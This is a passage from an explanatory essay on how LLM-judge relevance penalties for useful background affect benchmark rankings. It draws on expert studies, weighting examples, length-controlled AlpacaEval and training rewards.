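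The researchers plan to release the annotations with their code, which should make it easy to check the direction of the disagreement between judge and expert. Someone would need to count the paragraphs that only the judge flagged and those that only the expert flagged, then sort each group into useful background and off-topic material. Comparing totals is not enough, because a judge could flag as many paragraphs as the expert but choose different ones.

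### Rubrics and rankings

The same experts compared three ways of writing the coverage rubrics. The benchmark's method extracts points from the answers of ten systems and merges the ones that overlap. The alternatives were rubrics that people wrote for *OpenScholar* (2024), the project behind the benchmark's predecessor, and rubrics that a language model wrote from memory. Across 25 questions, the benchmark's rubrics won 70% of their pairwise comparisons, the language model's won 40%, and the human-written ones won 28%.

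This result suggests that a short human-written list may leave out points that experts think deserve credit. But the experts were asked to consider how well a rubric covered important content, how comprehensive it was, and how useful it was for grading. The first two criteria favour rubrics with more points, so the result doesn't show that experts would want all those points in an answer.

Pooling answers to build a rubric also gives an advantage to the systems that supplied them. When Bragg and colleagues rebuilt the rubrics without each of five systems in turn, three of the systems lost an average of 2.5 percentage points of coverage, and the other two lost less than one. In a separate test with rubrics drawn from only four systems, the average loss was five points. A system that adds unusual but useful background is therefore more likely to get credit for it if its answers helped shape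 the rubric.

The experts and the benchmark ranked the six systems as follows, using overall preferences and final scores.

| System | Experts | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | 1 | 1 |
| Small model trained on Asta Scholar QA's answers | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The two rankings put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.47. Bragg and colleagues report that figure, but the later study gives 0.40. The rankings differ mostly on Elicit. Without it, the correlation is 0.80 according to Bragg and colleagues and 0.70 according to the later study.

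It would be a mistake to blame the relevance score for Elicit's position. Bragg and colleagues attribute the high scores of Elicit and Asta Scholar QA to their citations. The experts often found Elicit's claims confusing, and the researchers suspect that converting its reports to a common format made them less appealing. (Asta Scholar QA is the Allen Institute's own system, but the experts also ranked it first.)

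### The case for penalising extra material

Even true and useful background takes time to read. Answer A has 10 words and Answer B has 56, so at 240 words a minute they take about 3 and 14 seconds. Few people would mind the difference, but it grows quickly as reports get longer. The experts who marked each report for relevance, coverage and citations took an average of 90 minutes per set of three.

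Extra material can also make the answer harder to find. Someone with bleeding gums who has to read about collagen and citrus trees before learning the cause of scurvy can fairly complain, even if every sentence is true. Putting the cause first would largely solve this problem without removing anything. But a score based on the share of relevant paragraphs ignores their order, so it gives developers no reason to make that change.

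Probably the strongest reason to penalize extra claims is that each one needs checking. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with two claims, like A, then has a 4% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with eight, like B, has a 15% chance. For a reader who needed only the cause, most of the risk in B comes from claims they didn't need.

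Automatic checks don't remove the risk. In the citation test, the judge and a human disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, which the judge rated as fully supported and the human did not. Some of those claims may still have been true, since the test only measured whether the cited sources supported them. But a reader who relied on the judge would have trusted many claims that the citations didn't fully support.

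Scoring coverage alone rewards systems for including everything they can, so a benchmark also needs something to balance it. Of ScholarQA-CS2's four scores, only relevance directly discourages off-topic paragraphs.

These are good reasons to penalize extra material, but not necessarily through the relevance score. Reading time depends on length, whether the answer is buried depends on order, and the risk of error depends on how many claims there are and how accurate they are. If all three lower the relevance score, readers can't tell from it which problem an answer has, and an accurate, well-placed sentence on treatment is scored as though it had nothing to do with scurvy.

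### Which reader to ask

The right amount of background also depends on the reader. Deep experts in the Allen Institute study graded answers to questions about subjects they already knew, so they probably needed the least background. They were also best able to notice when a seemingly unrelated fact mattered. A newcomer might want more explanation but be unable to tell whether it was accurate or important.

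The researchers recommend choosing annotators to fit the purpose of the evaluation. Deep experts suit tests of detailed technical content, while near-experts may better indicate what general users want. Neither group includes complete beginners, so the study can't show how much detail they would find useful.

The benchmark also can't show how experts would grade answers to short factual questions. Ai2 says it calls for comprehensive reports in the style of deep research. An expert who expects a literature review will probably accept a paragraph of background that would seem excessive in an answer to "What causes scurvy?"

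Experts' own answers are not a reliable guide to the right amount of detail either. In *OpenScholar*, experts preferred one system's answers to those written by other experts 51% of the time, and a second system's 70% of the time. They may have had reasons other than detail, but the result suggests that what an expert leaves out is not always irrelevant.

Medical questions need their own test, because omitting a warning can do harm and a long answer can make a warning easy to miss. A suitable starting point is CQA-Eval, a study described by OpenTrain, which summarises research papers. Physicians assessed answers that other physicians or language models had written to 300 real patient questions. They judged correctness, relevance and the disclosure of risks, and the study compared ratings of whole answers with ratings of single sentences.

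That comparison could help show whether doctors accept more background, such as the collagen claim, when they judge it in context. Patients should also say how much detail they wanted in the same answers, because doctors can judge whether the advice is sound but may misjudge what a worried patient already knows.

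## How the penalty changes rankings of models

Developers mostly choose between models by their average scores over many answers, so an unfair score on one answer may not matter much. A scoring error changes a ranking only if it lowers some models' averages more than others', by enough to reverse their order.

Suppose model T gives terse answers, model K gives knowledge-rich ones, and a judge produces these averages.

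| Model | Correctness | Relevance | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| K | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 |

K is right more often, but T ranks first. If relevance has weight w and correctness has weight 1 − w, T scores 0.80 + 0.15w and K scores 0.90 − 0.15w. K therefore leads only if relevance has less than a third of the weight. ScholarQA-CS2 gives relevance a quarter of the weight, which would put K ahead by 0.025.

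Suppose the judge was too strict, and K's relevance would also have been 0.95 without the penalty for useful background. K's equally weighted average would then have been 0.925, which is 0.05 higher than T's. Because relevance has half the weight, any penalty above 0.10 on K alone puts T ahead, and K's penalty was 0.20. If T's correctness had been 0.65, K would have stayed ahead despite the same penalty.

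A penalty that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking. If the judge also took 0.20 off T's relevance, T would average 0.775 and K would lead by 0.05 again. The penalty therefore matters more when comparing models with different styles than when comparing two versions of one model, unless the new version says noticeably more or less.

This reasoning applies to weighted averages, but with a harmonic mean, which LiveRAG used, even a uniform penalty can change the order. A system that scores 0.95 for correctness and 0.82 for relevance has a harmonic mean of 0.880, ahead of one that scores 0.80 and 0.96, which has 0.873. Subtracting 0.20 from both relevance scores lowers the means to 0.750 and 0.779, putting the second system ahead.

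### A lead that depends on the weight

Sutradhar and colleagues compared two real workplace systems that resemble T and K. Onyx gives terser answers, and ReAct gives fuller ones. Both ran on the same model, so the contrast comes from how the systems search and write, not from how much the model knows.

The table shows how much weight relevance would need to cancel ReAct's lead, based on the published scores. The lead without relevance is calculated from the other four scores, weighted in their original proportions.

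| Questions | ReAct's lead without relevance | Onyx's lead on relevance | Relevance weight that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe project | 0.060 | 0.042 | 59% |
| VS Code project | 0.029 | 0.075 | 28% |
| Cloud project | 0.132 | 0.043 | 75% |
| Data platform project | 0.079 | 0.122 | 39% |
| Short-answer questions from all projects | 0.018 | 0.109 | 14% |

Relevance made up 15% of the score, so ReAct kept its lead on every project and lost it only on the short-answer questions. If relevance had made up half of the score, Onyx would have come first on two of the four projects.

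Sutradhar and colleagues chose the weights by their own judgment. They gave relevance a low weight because they regard it mainly as a way to diagnose retrieval problems. Another team could just as reasonably give it 30% and get a different winner on the VS Code project. Each project also has only 22 to 28 questions, so some of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

### Biases that barely moved rankings

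Judges can favour longer answers and still rank models much as people do. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) had audio models compare spoken versions of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. To test for verbosity bias, it used pairs that people had called ties and in which one answer was at least five tokens longer. Every judge significantly favoured the longer answer, but GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the models correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking.

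Manakul and colleagues give two explanations. The bias mainly affected answers of similar quality, and ties made up only about 20% of the data. The bias also did not favour particular models, so it was close to a uniform error.

The second condition might not hold for knowledge-rich answers, because how much background a model adds is part of its style. Suppose one model had always given the longer answer, and the judge had always chosen it in the tied pairs. Counting a tie as half a win, that model's win rate would have been 10 percentage points too high, which is enough to reorder models of similar quality. A relevance penalty could also reorder them, by making that model's win rate too low. Manakul and colleagues did not recompute the ranking with the bias removed, so the correlation doesn't show how many places the bias moved any model.

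*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks by having a judge choose between pairs of answers without seeing the correct one. On four of the benchmarks, this ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy. In about 58% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on something other than correctness. Yet correcting for length, formatting and a preference for models from the judge's own family barely changed the rankings.

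One reason is that some of the judge's other cues were informative. Some models repeat themselves after giving their final answer, and answers that did this were more often wrong. On 500 pairs, adding such repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The effect disappeared when only one of the two answers was correct. Penalizing repetition therefore probably helped the judge rank the models by accuracy.

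Penalising useful background could instead move the ranking away from accuracy, if the more accurate models add more of it. Remeli and Hardt did not test this, because they asked the judge which answer was more likely to be correct, not which was more relevant. They also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which removed the closest comparisons, but they report that this filtering had only a limited effect.

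### When nearly every answer is relevant

Relevance scores are sometimes too similar to affect a ranking. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) compared seven ways of answering questions from documents. An LLM judge scored relevance from 0 to 3 and gave a 3 to the vast majority of answers from every system.

On about 14,200 answerable questions about fictitious people and events, the two best systems were each correct more than 13,400 times and the worst only 5,921 times. The relevance score hardly distinguished a system with about 94% accuracy from one with about 42%.

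This is a ceiling effect: most scores are too close to the maximum to show differences. If T and K both scored 0.98 for relevance, correctness would decide their order at any relevance weight below 100%. The relevance score would be harmless but uninformative. A method that combines ranks instead of scores, such as a Borda count, is an exception because it treats a lead of 0.001 as a full place.

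Human ratings can also be close to the maximum for nearly every answer. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which covers searches about baby care and pregnancy, 96.6% of Google's AI Overviews were rated highly relevant and only about 1% had low relevance. Human ratings were also close to the maximum in two of the three experiments by Rehman and colleagues, where the automatic metric averaged only 0.950 and 0.883.

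If people find every answer fully relevant, differences in a metric's scores must come from something other than relevance as those people understand it. A strict judge's scores could vary more than a lenient one's because some models add more background than others. If so, ranking models by those scores would rank them by how brief their answers are, and the extra variation would not show that the strict judge is more useful.

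### Larger and specialised models

Larger and specialised models usually contain more knowledge, so their answers might go further beyond the question and lose more relevance points. A search in December 2026 found no benchmark that shows this. The closest results are mostly about faithfulness.

In their telecom study, Roychowdhury and colleagues found that a model they had adapted to telecom text answered some questions from its own knowledge, which lowered its faithfulness score and raised its factual correctness score. K shows the same pattern, except that its relevance score falls instead of its faithfulness score. A ranking based on a weighted average of the two scores would depend on the weights.

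*CLAPNQ* (2024) shows that the specialised model can also be the terse one. GPT-3.5 and Mistral often gave much longer answers than a small model trained on the benchmark's own concise answers. These longer answers contained most of the reference material, but the researchers described the extra information as irrelevant. If they were right, lower relevance scores for the two general models would have been fair.

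Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, tested models on 760 questions about UK public health guidance. The medium and large models typically passed the judge's completeness and clarity tests on 88% to 97% of answers, but the best model passed the faithfulness test on only 64%, because models tended to add guidance that the question did not strictly require.

The judge in that test had only the passage from which the question was written, so a knowledge-rich answer could fail for including advice from another official passage. This problem affected every model, so it probably lowered their scores much more than it changed their order, although Feldman and colleagues did not test this.

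### Checks on a ranking

The easiest check is to report relevance separately and recompute the ranking without it. If the order stays the same, the dispute about background doesn't affect the choice of model. If the order changes, as it does for T and K, someone needs to read a sample of the answers that lost relevance points. Dropping relevance permanently would be a poor fix because models could then add off-topic material without losing points.

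Varying the credit for useful claims gives a more precise check. Suppose 20% of K's claims are useful and 5% are off-topic, while none of T's are useful and 5% are off-topic. If a useful claim earns credit c, K's relevance is 0.75 + 0.20c and T's stays at 0.95.

| Credit for a useful claim | K's relevance | K's equal average | T's equal average | K leads if relevance has a weight below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
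| 0 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.875 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 100% |

With equal weights, K leads if a useful claim earns more than half credit. A developer who thinks such claims deserve more than half can choose K without settling on an exact figure.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) ran this kind of check on a test of factual recall. The test asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and multiplied a score for whether each reference was real by a score for whether it was relevant. An LLM judge labelled each reference relevant, partly relevant or not relevant, and partly relevant references normally got half credit. Varying that credit from 0 to 1 hardly changed the ranking of the models, and the correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.997.

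This is a good result for the method, because the credit for partial relevance was the least certain part of the scoring. Nearly all disagreements between the judge and human raters were about whether a reference was relevant or only partly relevant.

But the judge was rating references, not answers, so the result doesn't show that rankings of knowledge-rich answers are equally stable. The models also differed so much in overall quality (Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85) that a change in partial credit could hardly have reversed their order. Comparing models that nearly always answer correctly would be a harder test of whether rankings are stable.

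### Adjusting for length

Evaluators can also adjust scores statistically for length. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which corrected the scores of the popular benchmark AlpacaEval. In that benchmark, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's main score was the share of comparisons it won.

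That score was easy to manipulate. A model identical to the baseline should win 50% of the time. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise cut the rate to 22.9%.

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate the win rate if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

Probability of winning = logistic(M + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + D)

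M is the difference in quality between the model and the baseline, and D accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the estimated effect of length. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. After the regression was fitted, the length term was set to zero and the predicted probabilities were averaged over all the instructions.

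With the adjustment, the same prompts for concise and detailed answers moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The adjustment also changed the leaderboard a lot. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places.

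However, longer answers often contain more information, and the adjustment removes credit for that too. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that repeating GPT-4's answer three times made it less likely to win, although it was much longer. Answers written to be detailed won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. So if K wins because it explains more, setting the length term to zero can remove some of its credit for those explanations.

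Hu and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. K's answers would then have to beat other detailed answers, so they couldn't win just by including more detail. But T's and K's answers would be compared with different references, so their win rates would not directly show which model's answers a reader would prefer.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression's estimate can also be poor unless each model gives both short and long answers, which AlpacaEval does not check. If K's answers are always long, the regression has little basis for separating the effect of length from that of knowledge. The adjusted score can still be manipulated, too. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), asking one model for different lengths moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

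AlpacaEval's adjustment corrects for judges that reward length. The same regression would give points back to K if it were applied to a relevance score that falls with length. This would offset the unfair penalty for useful background, but also the fair penalty for off-topic claims, because the regression uses only the length of the extra text. Varying the credit for useful claims avoids this problem, but someone has to label the claims first. A length-adjusted ranking is best reported alongside the unadjusted one.

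### Relevance as a training reward

A penalty that lowers every model's score equally leaves their rankings unchanged, but it can still matter in training. Many training methods sample several answers to a question from the same model, score them and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a terse answer gets 0.95 for relevance and an equally correct knowledge-rich one gets 0.75, training on that score favours the terse answer.

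Some reward criteria have wording that could penalise useful background. One set in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) gives 9 or 10 points to a highly relevant response and 6 to 8 to one that "includes some unnecessary information". But the same set awards up to 10 points for detail, so useful background could gain as many points as it loses. The example doesn't show how training on such a reward would affect a model.

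There is better evidence that models learn length preferences from the reward used to train them. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that were better at preferring a good concise answer to a worse long one produced models that relied less on length to win comparisons. Hu and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the win rates of models of three sizes. The gains were smaller against references of similar length, so length accounted for part of the improvement.

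A reward that penalises background would therefore plausibly teach a model to leave it out, but neither study tested this by training a model on a relevance penalty and counting the useful claims before and after. Such a test would also need to count off-topic claims, since a model that dropped only those would have improved.
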